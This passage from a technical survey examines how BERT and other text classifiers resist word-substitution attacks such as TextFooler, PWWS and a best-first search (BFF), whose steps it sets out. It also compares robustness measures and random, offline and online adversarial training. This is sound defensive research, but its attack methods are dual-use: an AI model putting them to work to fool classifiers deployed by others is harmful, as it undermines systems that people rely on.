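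The two bounds were often far apart. For single-word changes in SST sentences with one set of 50-dimensional embeddings, the lower bound averaged 0.007 of the greatest possible distance between words, and the upper bound averaged 0.646. Part of this gap comes from the method. When the search found no successful substitution, La Malfa and colleagues used the greatest possible distance as the upper bound. The lower bound covers every point in a region of embedding space, and most of those points correspond to no word, so an error there may be impossible for an attacker to cause. But for some IMDB reviews, the lower bound exceeded the greatest possible distance, which proves that replacing any one word with any other would leave the output unchanged.

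### The share of harmless alterations

An attacker needs only one adversarial example. Someone who happens to word a review differently is not searching for errors, so for ordinary use it matters more how common adversarial examples are. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls their share among the inputs around a given input the adversarial density. Yang and colleagues measure the opposite quantity, the share of permitted alterations that the classifier still labels correctly:

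$$PR = \frac{\text{correctly labelled texts with at most } r \text{ changes}}{\text{all texts with at most } r \text{ changes}}.$$

An input with a $PR$ of 0.95 has an adversarial density of 5%. A $PR$ of exactly 1 means the classifier is robust on that input.

Exact counts are out of reach for long texts. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) describes an exact counting algorithm for neural networks in general, but it has to call a verification program many times and quickly becomes unworkable on real problems. Yang and colleagues instead draw $n$ texts at random, with equal probability, and use the share that the classifier labels correctly as their estimate, $\widehat{PR}$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, limits the chance of a large error:

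$$\Pr\bigl(|\widehat{PR} - PR| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To keep this chance below $\delta$, one needs

$$n > \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Yang and colleagues chose $\varepsilon = 0.025$ and $\delta = 0.005$, which require 4,794 samples, and they drew 5,000. Each estimate therefore has at least a 99.5% chance of lying within 2.5 percentage points of the true share. The size of the attack space does not appear in the formula, so 5,000 samples give the same guarantee for a million texts as for $10^{37}$. Halving $\varepsilon$ for greater precision quadruples the number of samples needed.

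They applied this to 1,000 test inputs per dataset, with up to 25% of the words changed. BERT's estimated share was above 0.9 for 90.66% of IMDB reviews, although the attack had fooled it on 89.9% of reviews within the same limit. If both figures describe the same reviews, at least 80% of them had both an adversarial example and a share above 0.9. On MR, 90.97% of sentences had a share above 0.9 for BERT, compared with 79.22% for the recurrent network.

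Most texts in an attack space are heavily altered, so a typical random sample for an average IMDB review would change around 50 words, provided enough of its words have substitutes. BERT usually labels such a text correctly, yet an attack can make it mislabel the review with four or five well-chosen changes. Similarly, Jin and colleagues found that random substitutions on MR lowered accuracy far less than TextFooler's choices did.

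Yang and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples of this kind are ordinary generalisation errors, and that this explains why BERT copes well with everyday variation in wording. Their argument depends on people choosing between synonyms at random. Real writers choose words to fit the context and rarely change a quarter of a text at random, so the estimate is probably weak evidence about everyday accuracy, good or bad. The 0.9 threshold is also lenient, since a classifier could mislabel nearly one in ten random rewordings of a review and still pass.

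Sampling provides even less information about attacks. If one text in a million is adversarial, 5,000 random draws have only a 0.5% chance of including one, so the estimated share of non-adversarial texts will almost certainly be 1. At that rate, an attack space of $10^{37}$ texts would still contain $10^{31}$ adversarial examples.

### Counting every one-word change

With only one changed word, exact counts are possible even if the replacement can be any word at all. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, tried all of the roughly 30,000 words in BERT's vocabulary at every position of each sentence. For each word $w$, they define $\kappa(w)$ as the share of correctly classified sentences whose label changes when $w$ replaces a word at one or more positions. Their robustness measure $\rho$ is the share of sentence-word pairs for which no position changes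 the label. It follows from the average of $\kappa$ over the vocabulary $V$:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V}\kappa(w).$$

The exact values for BERT were 90.9% on AG News and 83.8% on MR. Computing them took 197 and 115 hours on one graphics processor, or about 12 and 7 minutes per sentence.

Even at a $\rho$ of 90.9%, about 2,700 of the 30,000 words can change the label of an average AG News item. Xu and colleagues exploited this with an attack that tries only the 50 words with the highest $\kappa$. It succeeded on 82.7% of AG News items and 93.5% of MR sentences, changing a single word each time. People judged that 87% of the altered AG News items and 93% of the altered MR sentences had kept their original label.

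The measure ignores meaning and fluency, so if replacing "good" with "terrible" changes the classifier's label, the change counts as a robustness failure even when the new label is correct. A perfect classifier of film reviews would therefore score below 100%.

Because exact counts are slow, Xu and colleagues also estimate $\rho$. They use gradients to guess which replacements are most likely to change the label, test those first and stop after a run of failures. This search can miss label changes but never counts false ones, so the estimate is an upper bound on $\rho$. The table gives these estimates for BERT on MR after different kinds of training, along with the success rate of the one-word attack.

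| Training | $\rho$, training sentences (%) | $\rho$, test sentences (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.4 | 77.2 | 93.5 |
| With random one-word changes | 98.2 | 80.7 | 84.2 |
| Adversarial, by Yoo and Qi's method | 90.4 | 76.2 | 69.3 |
| Xu and colleagues' mix of random and gradient-chosen changes | 99.8 | 83.1 | 61.8 |

After training with Xu and colleagues' mix, almost no word could change the label of a training sentence, but $\rho$ rose by only six points on test sentences. Measuring robustness on the training data would have made this defence look nearly perfect.

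The ranking also depends on the measure. Yoo and Qi's method slightly lowered $\rho$ on test sentences, while random changes raised it, but Yoo and Qi's method did much more to stop the attack. An attacker needs only one harmful alteration per sentence, so a defence can remove many of them and still leave most sentences vulnerable.

### Fixed and regenerated test sets

Accuracy under attack also depends on which model the attack targeted. Some researchers attack the original classifier once, save the texts that fooled it and use them to test every later model. Si and colleagues call this static attack evaluation. In targeted attack evaluation, the researcher runs the attack again on each model. Static evaluation takes much less computation because later models only have to classify the saved texts.

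Si and colleagues compared the two by fine-tuning BERT again with only the random seed changed. The seed sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights of the new layer. They added no defence, so the new models should have been about as vulnerable as the old one. The table gives the models' accuracy on 488 IMDB test reviews.

| Model | Clean (%) | PWWS, fixed set (%) | PWWS, fresh attack (%) | TextFooler, fixed set (%) | TextFooler, fresh attack (%) |
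|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 97.34 | 23.36 | 23.36 | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| BERT, new seed | 96.72 | 69.88 | 25.61 | 76.64 | 1.64 |
| BERT, another new seed | 97.13 | 65.78 | 30.12 | 76.23 | 2.46 |

On TextFooler's fixed set, the original model labelled 17 reviews correctly (3.48%), while the model trained with the first new seed labelled 374 correctly (76.64%). Under a fresh attack, the new model labelled only eight correctly. TextFooler had chosen each substitution in the fixed set for its effect on the original model, and a model with slightly different weights makes errors on other combinations. The fixed set still lowered the new models' accuracy by about 20 points compared with clean text. On SST-2, new seeds raised BERT's accuracy on TextFooler's fixed set from 5.66% to about 45%, but accuracy fell to about 3% under a fresh attack.

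Every ADA experiment retrains the classifier, and retraining alone can produce a large gain on a fixed set of adversarial examples, so such a gain is no evidence that ADA works. Si and colleagues found that models trained with ADA did well on the fixed sets and poorly under fresh attacks. They list Ren and colleagues' PWWS paper among those that used a fixed set, so much of the gain it reports from adversarial training may come from retraining alone. Not all papers make clear which kind of evaluation they used, and Si and colleagues had to email some researchers to find out.

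Fresh attacks are a much better test, but their results also vary with the seed. Si and colleagues published results from four runs of each model without any defence: the original, two with new seeds, and the baseline for their main experiments. The next table compares the range of those results with their result for ADA, all under fresh attacks. RoBERTa is a version of BERT pretrained for longer on more text.

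| Model and dataset | Attack | Four runs without defence (%) | With ADA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | PWWS | 14.8–20.3 | 27.2 |
| BERT, SST-2 | TextFooler | 3.0–5.7 | 9.0 |
| BERT, IMDB | PWWS | 23.4–30.1 | 25.8 |
| BERT, IMDB | TextFooler | 1.6–3.5 | 3.1 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | PWWS | 25.5–32.1 | 25.3 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | TextFooler | 3.3–9.3 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | PWWS | 16.0–28.1 | 24.8 |
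| RoBERTa, IMDB | TextFooler | 1.8–6.4 | 12.5 |

ADA is clearly above the range in three of the eight comparisons and barely above it in a fourth. With BERT, it helped on the short SST-2 sentences, but on IMDB reviews it did no better than a lucky seed. The pattern does not hold for RoBERTa, whose clearest gain was on IMDB under TextFooler. Four runs give only a rough idea of the normal variation, and each row has only one ADA result. A gain of one or two points under a fresh attack, such as BERT's on IMDB, could easily be chance.

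## The argument that sampled examples cover too little

Si and colleagues call the number of adversarial examples in ADA "extremely insufficient" because the attack space is exponentially large. Jia and colleagues make the same argument against adding random samples, and Huang and colleagues think that neither random nor adversarial examples are likely to include the worst cases. None of these papers lays out the argument step by step, but it seems to be as follows.

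1. A classifier is robust at an input only if it labels every member of the attack space correctly.
2. Augmentation constrains the classifier directly only on the altered texts in the training set.
3. Those texts are a negligible share of the attack space.
4. Most attacks therefore remain possible after augmentation.

Step 1 is the definition of robustness. It is a reasonable standard against an attacker, as long as the texts in the attack space keep their original label.

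Step 2 is easiest to see in the training loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$, a number that is large when a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ of text $x$ a low probability. Training for robustness would ideally minimise the worst loss in the attack space $A(x_i)$ of each training text:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{x' \in A(x_i)} \ell(\theta; x', y_i).$$

Augmentation replaces the maximum with a sum over the original text, $x_i^{(0)}$, and $K$ altered copies:

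$$\min_\theta \sum_i \sum_{k=0}^{K} \ell(\theta; x_i^{(k)}, y_i).$$

The copies belong to the attack space, so the largest loss among them cannot exceed the largest loss in the whole space, but it can be far smaller. A low loss on the augmented data therefore does not limit the worst-case loss. However, training on one altered review indirectly changes the outputs for all the others, because the classifier uses the same parameters for every text.

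Step 3 holds for long texts but fails for very short ones. Jia and colleagues tried at most 64 copies per review, and the median IMDB review in their data has $10^{31}$ possible versions. A sample of 64 is a share of $6.4 \times 10^{-30}$, and covering even 1% of the versions would take $10^{29}$ copies. An average SST-2 sentence in Ivgi and Berant's data has about 28 versions, or about seven if an attacker may change only 10% of the words. Twelve random draws with replacement would reach, on average, about ten of the 28 or about six of the seven.

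Even where step 3 holds, the conclusion also requires the premise that training on the sampled texts does little to protect the classifier against the unsampled ones. Most of the disagreement is about this premise. The conclusion is also loosely worded, since an attacker needs only one successful alteration, not most of them.

### Three senses of coverage

"Coverage" can mean the fraction of altered texts in the attack space that appear in the training data. It can also mean whether training takes into account the text on which the model does worst. In a third sense, it means that training accounts for a whole region of embedding space, which contains all the allowed texts and also points between them that correspond to no sentence.

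A training set could contain all but one of $10^{31}$ possible texts and still miss the worst case, if the missing text is the only adversarial example. A perfect search could cover the worst case with one text per training step, by finding the most damaging text for the current model each time. Online adversarial augmentation tries to approximate this, but its searches are imperfect.

A region can contain a huge number of texts and still have a short description. Take Huang and colleagues' sentence "you 've seen them a million times .", which has 26 versions with one typo and 2,951 with up to three. Let $x_0$ be the point in embedding space that represents the original sentence, and let $d_m$ be the step from there to the version with typo $m$. Huang and colleagues stretch every step to three times its length and take the convex hull of the stretched points and $x_0$. This region contains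 every version with three typos, because each is the average of three stretched points:

$$x_0 + d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl[(x_0 + 3d_1) + (x_0 + 3d_2) + (x_0 + 3d_3)\bigr].$$

Versions with one or two typos also lie inside the region, so 27 corner points are enough to describe a region containing all 2,951 altered sentences. But training on the corners alone would not make a neural network correct inside the region, and many points inside match no real sentence.

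These senses of coverage are easy to confuse. Si and colleagues say that their method, AMDA, covers a much larger proportion of the attack space than ADA does. AMDA trains on averages of the internal representations of two texts, and these averages usually don't correspond to any sentence. Training on them can hardly raise the share of sentences covered, so the claim makes sense only if it is about covering regions.

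### The chance of drawing an adversarial example

With random sampling, the size of the attack space matters less than $p$, the share of its members that are adversarial. One random draw misses the adversarial examples with probability $1-p$, and $K$ independent draws all miss with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance that the sample includes at least one adversarial example is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

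| Adversarial share $p$ | 4 draws | 64 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 6.2% |

If a tenth of the texts in the attack space are adversarial, 64 draws will almost certainly include an adversarial one, even though 64 is a tiny fraction of $10^{31}$. If one text in a thousand is adversarial, a developer would need 2,995 draws for a 95% chance of including one.

For BERT on IMDB, the lower value of $p$ is probably closer to the truth for many reviews. Yang and colleagues estimated that for 90.66% of reviews, fewer than a tenth of the permitted alterations were adversarial, so 0.1 is near the top of the usual range. Ivgi and Berant's results suggest that $p$ is often much smaller. They attacked BERT with up to 2,000 random draws per review, and separately with a best-first search, which can return to an earlier candidate when later substitutions don't help. BERT's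 accuracy was 73.1% under the random attack and 49.9% under the search.

At least 23% of the reviews therefore had an adversarial example that 2,000 random draws had missed. If one in a thousand of the possible texts for each of these reviews had been adversarial, the draws would have included one about 86% of the time. So $p$ is probably below 0.001 for most of them, assuming the draws were roughly uniform. At that rate, a set of four random copies of a review would include an adversarial example less than once in 250 sets. On BoolQ, with a large version of RoBERTa, the gap was smaller, with 62.1% accuracy under the random attack and 50.2% under the search.

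This calculation understates what random copies can do. A training set of 20,000 reviews with four copies each contains 80,000 altered texts, and even at $p = 0.001$ about 80 of them would be adversarial. What the model learns from these 80 may carry over to other reviews. Copies that the model already labels correctly also affect training, because the usual loss stays above zero until the correct label has a probability of one. If an alteration lowers that probability from 99% to 60%, the copy still produces a substantial update. But $p$ falls as training removes the common errors, so new copies become less likely to trigger the errors that remain.

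The calculation also doesn't apply to ADA, because every text that ADA adds was adversarial for the model under attack. ADA's weakness is that it usually adds only one such text per training input.

### Jia and colleagues' augmentation experiment

Jia and colleagues tested random augmentation on five small networks. For IMDB they trained a convolutional network, a recurrent network and a bag-of-words model, which averages the vectors of all the words in a review. For SNLI they trained a bag-of-words model and an attention model, which compares the words of the two sentences. All five started from GloVe vectors, a published set of word embeddings, but none had language-model pretraining like BERT's.

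For each training text, Jia and colleagues drew $K = 4$ altered copies uniformly at random from the attack space, then trained with the ordinary loss on the originals and copies. They then ran a new genetic attack on each finished model. The table gives accuracy under that attack.

| Dataset and model | Ordinary training (%) | With four random copies (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 | 34.6 | 25.0 |
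| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9 | 35.2 | 27.3 |
| IMDB, recurrent | 6.9 | 33.0 | 26.1 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 | 68.5 | 28.0 |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3 | 70.8 | 30.5 |

Augmentation helped almost as much on long IMDB reviews as on short SNLI sentences, which would be surprising if only the share of possible sentences sampled mattered. But certified training, which minimises a bound on the loss over the whole attack space, scored 32 to 40 points higher than augmentation on IMDB and only 3 to 6.5 points higher on SNLI. The larger gap on IMDB fits the coverage argument, since an SNLI attacker can change only one sentence of about eight words.

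Jia and colleagues also varied $K$ from 1 to 64 for the convolutional network, using 1,000 IMDB development reviews (reviews set aside for choosing settings). Augmentation improved robustness somewhat, but no value of $K$ gave high accuracy under attack. At $K = 64$ the training set is 65 times its original size, so training with a much larger $K$ would take a lot of computation.

They then looked at how many words the attack had to change to cause an error. With ordinary training, one was sometimes enough. The network labelled a review negative when the writer had "finally found" a worse movie, but positive when "found" was changed to "discovered". Other errors took many changes, such as 15 in a review where "looked very cheesy" became "seemed supremely dorky". Certified training removed nearly all the errors that required many changes, but augmentation did not. In 87% of the augmented network's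 errors under attack, it had given the original review's correct label a probability above 70%, compared with 92% after ordinary training and 14% after certified training.

Jia and colleagues attribute the persistent errors to the exponential number of ways to change many words. But the training copies were heavily altered throughout training, since a word with eight substitutes stays the same in only one random copy in nine, and the network still failed on other altered reviews. Part of the reason may be that random changes tend to cancel out, as some substitutes raise the probability of the correct label and others lower it. An attack combines substitutes that all lower that probability, and random copies rarely contain such a combination.

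Augmentation with adversarial examples can leave a different pattern of errors. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a test in which the attack produced new adversarial examples in every epoch (pass through the training data). The attack's success rate gradually fell, while the average share of words it had to replace rose at first and later declined, so the errors left at the end needed fewer changes. The paper suggests that the model first learns to resist heavily altered texts. If so, the many-word errors in Jia and colleagues' experiment probably came from choosing the copies at random rather than from augmentation itself. This explanation is tentative because the two papers used different attacks.

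Jia and colleagues' results are therefore weaker evidence against ADA than they may seem. Jia and colleagues never tested adversarial training, because running a search at every training step would have been too slow. They also used a language model to filter the attacker's substitutes but not the training substitutes, so some training copies lay outside the attack space at test time. Larger pretrained models may also learn more from each copy, although Ivgi and Berant's gain for BERT with four random copies, from 41.2% to 57.0% on IMDB, was no larger than Jia and colleagues' gain.

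### How many points a margin requires

In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) treat each of $n$ training examples as a point with $d$ coordinates and one of two labels. A classifier's margin is the shortest distance from any training point to the boundary where the predicted label changes. If the margin is zero, an arbitrarily small movement of some training point can change its predicted label.

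Rajput and colleagues ask how many augmented points a developer must add before every classifier that labels all the training data correctly has a positive margin. They consider every such classifier because many can fit the same data, and training is not guaranteed to find a good one.

A linear classifier's boundary is a straight line or its equivalent in higher dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, guaranteeing a margin around that boundary takes at least $d+1$ added points, however the developer chooses them. In two dimensions, a line can separate two points and still touch one of them, and ruling out every such line takes at least three added points. If the developer already knows the boundary with the largest possible margin, $\gamma^*$, then $d+1$ well-placed points are enough to guarantee that margin.

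A developer who knew that boundary would hardly need augmentation. In practice, the added points lie close to the training points, like a sentence with a few words replaced by synonyms. If each added point must stay within a fixed distance $r$ of a training point, some datasets require at least as many added points as training points. Rajput and colleagues prove this by placing the points of one class along a parabola. The tangent at any of these points separates the classes but touches that point, so the developer must add a point near each one to rule out its tangent.

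Random augmentation can require far more points. Suppose that each added point lies at distance $r$ from a training point, in a random direction. Let $N_{tot}$ be the total number of added points. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the smallest margin among linear classifiers that fit the data is at most

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N_{tot} + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}}.$$

For $d = 300$, the length of a GloVe vector, and $\delta = 0.05$, the guaranteed margin is at most about $0.31r$ after the developer adds 100,000 random points. This limit does not reach $r$ until the developer has added about $10^{64}$ points. So if $r$ is close to the best possible margin $\gamma^*$, the number of points needed to get near $\gamma^*$ grows exponentially with the dimension.

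A larger $r$ solves much of this problem. When the dimension $d$ is large, a random step is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so a step of length $r$ typically moves a point only about $r/\sqrt{d}$ towards the boundary. The developer can therefore take steps much longer than $\gamma^*$ before points start to land on the wrong side. If the developer adds $N$ points around each training point and keeps $r$ somewhat below $\sqrt{d/\log N}\,\gamma^*$, the data remain separable with high probability. A linear classifier that correctly labels the added points around a training point also correctly labels everything in their convex hull. With enough random points, the hull contains a ball around the training point whose radius is a guaranteed margin. Rajput and colleagues show that on the order of $nd^2$ points in total are enough to guarantee a constant fraction of $\gamma^*$.

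They extend the theory to nonlinear classifiers they call "respectful". If several training points with the same label fit inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, a respectful classifier gives that label to their entire convex hull. For some datasets, a positive margin then requires about $n(d+1)$ added points near the training points. That number is enough for any dataset if the developer places the added points well and within $\varepsilon$ of the training points.

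For text, this count is large but far smaller than the number of possible sentences. An average IMDB review of 215 words, with 300 numbers per word, has 64,500 coordinates. The formula $n(d+1)$ gives 64,501 added points per review, or about 1.6 billion for 25,000 reviews. Each review would need far more than four or 64 copies, but still only a tiny fraction of the $10^{31}$ possible sentences. The required number grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the number of possible sentences grows exponentially. If text classifiers met the assumptions of these theorems, ADA would have too few examples, but the share of possible sentences it covers would greatly exaggerate the shortage.

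Text classifiers meet the theorems' assumptions only loosely. Neural networks for text are not linear in their word embeddings, and nobody has shown that they are respectful. Rajput and colleagues point to evidence that image networks often keep the same label along straight lines between images of one class, but text networks may behave differently. The theorems also guard against the worst classifier that fits the data, even one that no real training procedure would produce, so a network might gain a margin from fewer points than the theorems require.

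A positive margin also differs from robustness to word substitutions. Replacing a word moves a review some distance in embedding space, and a margin smaller than that distance may not protect it. The boundary may also pass very close to a review in a direction that no allowed substitution takes, in which case the margin is tiny but an attacker can't exploit it. A review with 97 replaceable words and an average of 3.6 substitutes for each has only about 350 single-word changes, so substitutions can move it in far fewer than 64,500 independent directions.

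The minimum of $d+1$ points applies to any augmentation method, including ADA. The exponential and $nd^2$ results apply only to random noise, and Rajput and colleagues leave adaptive methods such as adversarial training as an open problem.

### Generalising from a few samples

The main objection to the coverage argument is that a classifier can correctly label sentences it wasn't trained on. IMDB's 25,000 training reviews are a negligible share of all possible film reviews, but BERT labels over 90% of new reviews correctly. If training on a tiny share of possible inputs always had little effect, ordinary training would fail too.

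Training on a few examples can protect a classifier against many attacks it has not seen, as a simple model shows. Suppose a classifier adds up a separate score for each word and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. The most damaging version of a positive review then has the lowest-scoring allowed word at every position. For an average IMDB review, an attacker or a developer could find this version by checking the 350 or so single-word changes, without searching their combinations. If training corrected the score of "movie" in one review, the correction would apply in every other review. In real networks, the effect of a substitution also depends on the surrounding words, so a few examples teach less than they would here, but probably much more than their share of the possible attacks suggests.

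Several experiments support the objection. Jia and colleagues' networks gained 25 to 31 points from four random copies per text. In Si and colleagues' own tests on AG News, ADA raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 47.50% to 66.97% under PWWS and from 25.53% to 44.61% under TextFooler, with new attacks on each model. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the number of adversarial examples is extremely insufficient, at least for news items of about 43 words. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) reports a test with even fewer examples, in which the attack altered only a randomly chosen 20% of the training texts. Retraining on these made the models less susceptible to the attack in almost all cases.

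*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* contains the clearest negative result. A recurrent network trained from scratch on the 25,000 IMDB training reviews plus 1,000 adversarial examples labelled nearly all of the added examples correctly but was no more robust on test reviews. The added examples, equal to 4% of the original training set, may have been too few, but the models and attacks in these experiments differ too much to show how the benefit depends on the number of examples.

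The comparison with ordinary training is also limited because clean accuracy is an average, which rare errors barely affect, while robustness at an input requires the classifier to be correct on every allowed substitution. Training on random copies could make adversarial examples so rare that further random sampling would almost never find one, but a search like TextFooler's might still do so.

A finite sample therefore cannot guarantee robustness for a long text. But covering only a small share of the possible sentences does not mean that the sample will have little effect on the classifier. A better reason to doubt random augmentation is that the remaining errors are rare, so random samples seldom include them.

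### Training texts and test texts

Augmentation can fail in two ways that look the same in a test result. The classifier may still misclassify unsampled versions of its training texts, which is a failure of coverage, or it may handle those well but misclassify altered versions of new texts, which is a failure to generalise.

The experiment with 1,000 adversarial examples does not show which of these happened. The network had clearly learned the added texts, but it might have failed on other alterations of the same reviews. The experimenters would have had to attack the training reviews again after retraining to find out. Xu and colleagues did measure errors from one-word changes on both training and test sentences, and found almost none remaining on the training sentences but many on the test sentences. Better coverage of the training sentences could therefore have helped very little in that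 case.

Jia and colleagues attacked only test and development reviews, so the modest benefit of raising $K$ to 64 has two possible explanations. Training on even 64 altered copies of each review may leave the network misclassifying most of the other altered versions that fool it. Or the network may have trouble applying what it learned to new reviews, in which case more copies of the same training reviews would help little.

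Their comparison with certified training favours the first explanation. The convolutional network scored about 40 points higher under attack after certified training than after augmentation, with the same architecture and original reviews. Those reviews therefore contained enough information for much better results on new reviews, but augmentation with four random copies did not achieve them. Some of the 40 points may not come from coverage, however, because certified training also favours networks whose outputs change little when words change. It also lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%.

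Running a new attack on the training texts would help a developer decide what to do next. If the attack often succeeds, more or better-chosen alterations of those texts may help. If it rarely succeeds while attacks on test texts still do, the developer probably needs more original texts, or a model that already represents synonyms similarly.

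## Random, offline and online augmentation compared

Ivgi and Berant ran the experiment that Jia and colleagues had considered too slow. They trained the same classifiers with random augmentation, offline augmentation from a single search against a fixed model, and online augmentation from a new search at every training step. They used BERT for SST-2 and IMDB and RoBERTa-large for BoolQ. Every method drew its altered texts from the same attack space, which allows changes to at most 10% of a text's words.

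Random augmentation added 1, 4, 8 or 12 randomly drawn versions of each training text before training began, which doesn't require running the classifier. Offline adversarial augmentation attacked a finished model once on each training text, then trained a new model on the original and altered texts. In online augmentation, half of each training batch was ordinary texts and half was altered texts that a search had just found by attacking the current model. The search was TextFooler, BFF (a new attack), or a random search that tries 1,000 versions of a text and keeps the one for which the model gives the correct label the lowest probability.

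Each search could run the classifier up to 1,000 times per text in training and 2,000 in testing. If BFF or the random search finds no error, it returns the hardest version it found, so some of the added texts are not strictly adversarial examples. Because the filter on substitutes depends only on the original text, Ivgi and Berant could compute the lists of allowed words in advance, without running a language model during training.

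Each finished model was tested with both BFF and TextFooler attacks on up to 1,000 development texts per dataset. A text counted as correct only if neither attack found an error.

### Best-first search

BFF stands for best-first search over a factorized graph. The graph links each text to the texts that differ from it by one further substitution. "Factorized" means that the search picks a position first and then a substitute.

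1. Start a list of candidates with the original text, and record the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.
2. Take the candidate with the lowest probability from the list. Stop if the classifier mislabels it.
3. At each position that may still change, insert one of the allowed synonyms at random and run the classifier. A low probability suggests that a change at this position does damage.
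4. At the most promising position, try every allowed synonym. Add the resulting texts to the list, and keep the other positions there for later.
5. Return to step 2. When the budget runs out, return the text with the lowest probability found so far.

Picking the position before the substitute saves many runs of the classifier. Testing every possible next change to an average IMDB review takes about 350 runs. BFF needs about 97 to compare positions and four more to compare substitutes. With a budget of 1,000 runs, BFF can make nearly ten changes, compared with fewer than three for a search that tests every possible change.

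The list of candidates lets BFF recover from a bad choice. In Ivgi and Berant's example, the best first change to a positive review lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.60, and the second-best lowers it to 0.65. No further change to the first text flips the label, but further changes to the second do, by lowering the probability to 0.45 or 0.40. A greedy search keeps only the 0.60 text and fails. BFF keeps the 0.65 text on its list and returns to it once the texts derived from the 0.60 text look worse.

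TextFooler can't return to earlier candidates, and it ranks the words only once, at the start. In Ivgi and Berant's tests, TextFooler found many errors quickly and then levelled off, while BFF overtook it after a few hundred runs of the classifier. BFF found fewer errors when it couldn't return to earlier candidates, especially on BoolQ.

### Results

The table gives accuracy under the combined attack. The slowdown is training time on IMDB, including the time spent on attacks, relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

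| Training | IMDB (%) | IMDB slowdown | BoolQ (%) | SST-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2 | 1 | 50.0 | 80.5 |
| Offline, 1 random version | 50.3 | 1.5 | 52.2 | 83.5 |
| Offline, 4 random versions | 57.0 | 4.5 | 58.4 | 83.6 |
| Offline, 8 random versions | 60.9 | 8.0 | 61.3 | 83.3 |
| Offline, 12 random versions | 60.1 | 11.5 | 63.0 | 84.2 |
| Offline, 1 TextFooler version | 49.0 | 56.1 | 61.5 | 83.5 |
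| Offline, 1 BFF version | 54.3 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 84.6 |
| Online random search | 68.5 | 249.3 | 66.0 | 84.9 |
| Online TextFooler | 67.4 | 58.0 | 65.3 | 84.0 |
| Online BFF | 78.9 | 270.7 | 68.7 | 85.3 |

Online BFF did best on all three datasets, and clean accuracy also rose, from 93.4% to 94.2% on IMDB and from 84.5% to 86.5% on BoolQ. But it is so slow that if ordinary fine-tuning on IMDB took an hour, online BFF would take more than eleven days.

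The IMDB results for the searched and online methods come from one run each. The random-augmentation results are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.1 points on IMDB, so differences of two or three points on IMDB mean little.

Ivgi and Berant conclude that offline augmentation with a search attack "seems misguided", since random sampling is faster and at least as good. This is fair for IMDB, where 12 random versions beat one BFF version by almost six points in about a fifth of the time, but too strong for the other datasets. On SST-2, one BFF version gave slightly higher accuracy than 12 random versions and took slightly less time (5.4 times the ordinary training time, compared with 6.3). On BoolQ, one TextFooler version and eight random versions were nearly equal in accuracy and training time.

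The comparison also gives random sampling up to 12 altered texts per original and the search only one. With one altered text each, BFF's choice beat the random one on every dataset: 54.3% against 50.3% on IMDB, 62.3% against 52.2% on BoolQ, and 84.6% against 83.5% on SST-2. The BoolQ difference is well outside the normal variation between runs, but the other two are less certain. A searched example therefore probably helps the model more than a random one, at least if the search is good. TextFooler's version was no better than a random one on IMDB or SST-2, possibly because TextFooler stops as soon as it has fooled the old model, often after few changes, and a retrained model tends to make different errors.

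The experiment didn't include training on 12 versions of each text found by search, so it can't show whether random sampling would still be competitive if both methods used the same number of versions. Attacking each review 12 times would have required far more than 60 times the computation of ordinary training.

### What the random results refute

Training BERT on a dozen random versions of each IMDB review raised its accuracy under attack by 19 points, even though an attacker can turn an average review into roughly $10^{37}$ texts. This contradicts the premise that training on sampled texts does little to protect a classifier against the texts left out. The gain is too large to be explained by the choice of random seed.

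The results are consistent with the weaker form of the coverage argument. With 12 random versions per review, BERT labelled 93.7% of unaltered reviews correctly but only 60.1% under attack, so the attacks fooled it on about a third of all reviews. Increasing the number of versions from 8 to 12 brought no improvement on IMDB, and Jia and colleagues similarly found little benefit from using up to 64. On BoolQ, accuracy was still rising slowly at 12 versions.

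Online random search shows that choosing the examples matters more than their number. The model trains on one altered version of each review per pass through the data, so three passes use only three versions per review. Training on these gave 68.5% on IMDB, compared with 60.1% for 12 unselected versions. The search took so long because it tried 3,000 versions to find the three.

### Repeating a search or improving it

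A developer with more computing time can run the attack more often or use a better one. On IMDB, running the attack more often helped more. Moving from offline to online training added 18.4 points with TextFooler and 24.6 with BFF. Replacing TextFooler with BFF added 5.3 points offline and 11.5 online. Online TextFooler took about as long as offline BFF and scored 13 points higher. Running the attack more often also helped more on BoolQ, but the gains were much smaller, at 3.8 points for TextFooler and 6.4 for BFF.

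The usual explanation for the online gain is that online examples follow the model as it changes. An offline example targets the weaknesses of a model that the developer then discards. But online training also gives the model a different altered version of each text on each of its three passes, whereas offline training repeats the same version. Variety may account for some of the online gain, since going from one random version to four raised accuracy on IMDB by 6.7 points without any adaptation to the model. Training on three different versions of each text, all found by searching against a fixed model, would have separated the two effects.

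Methods that change embeddings instead of words can repeat their attacks with far less computation. One of them, FreeLB, reached 62.5% on IMDB, better than any of the offline methods, with training only 1.8 times slower than usual.

### Short sentences with few versions

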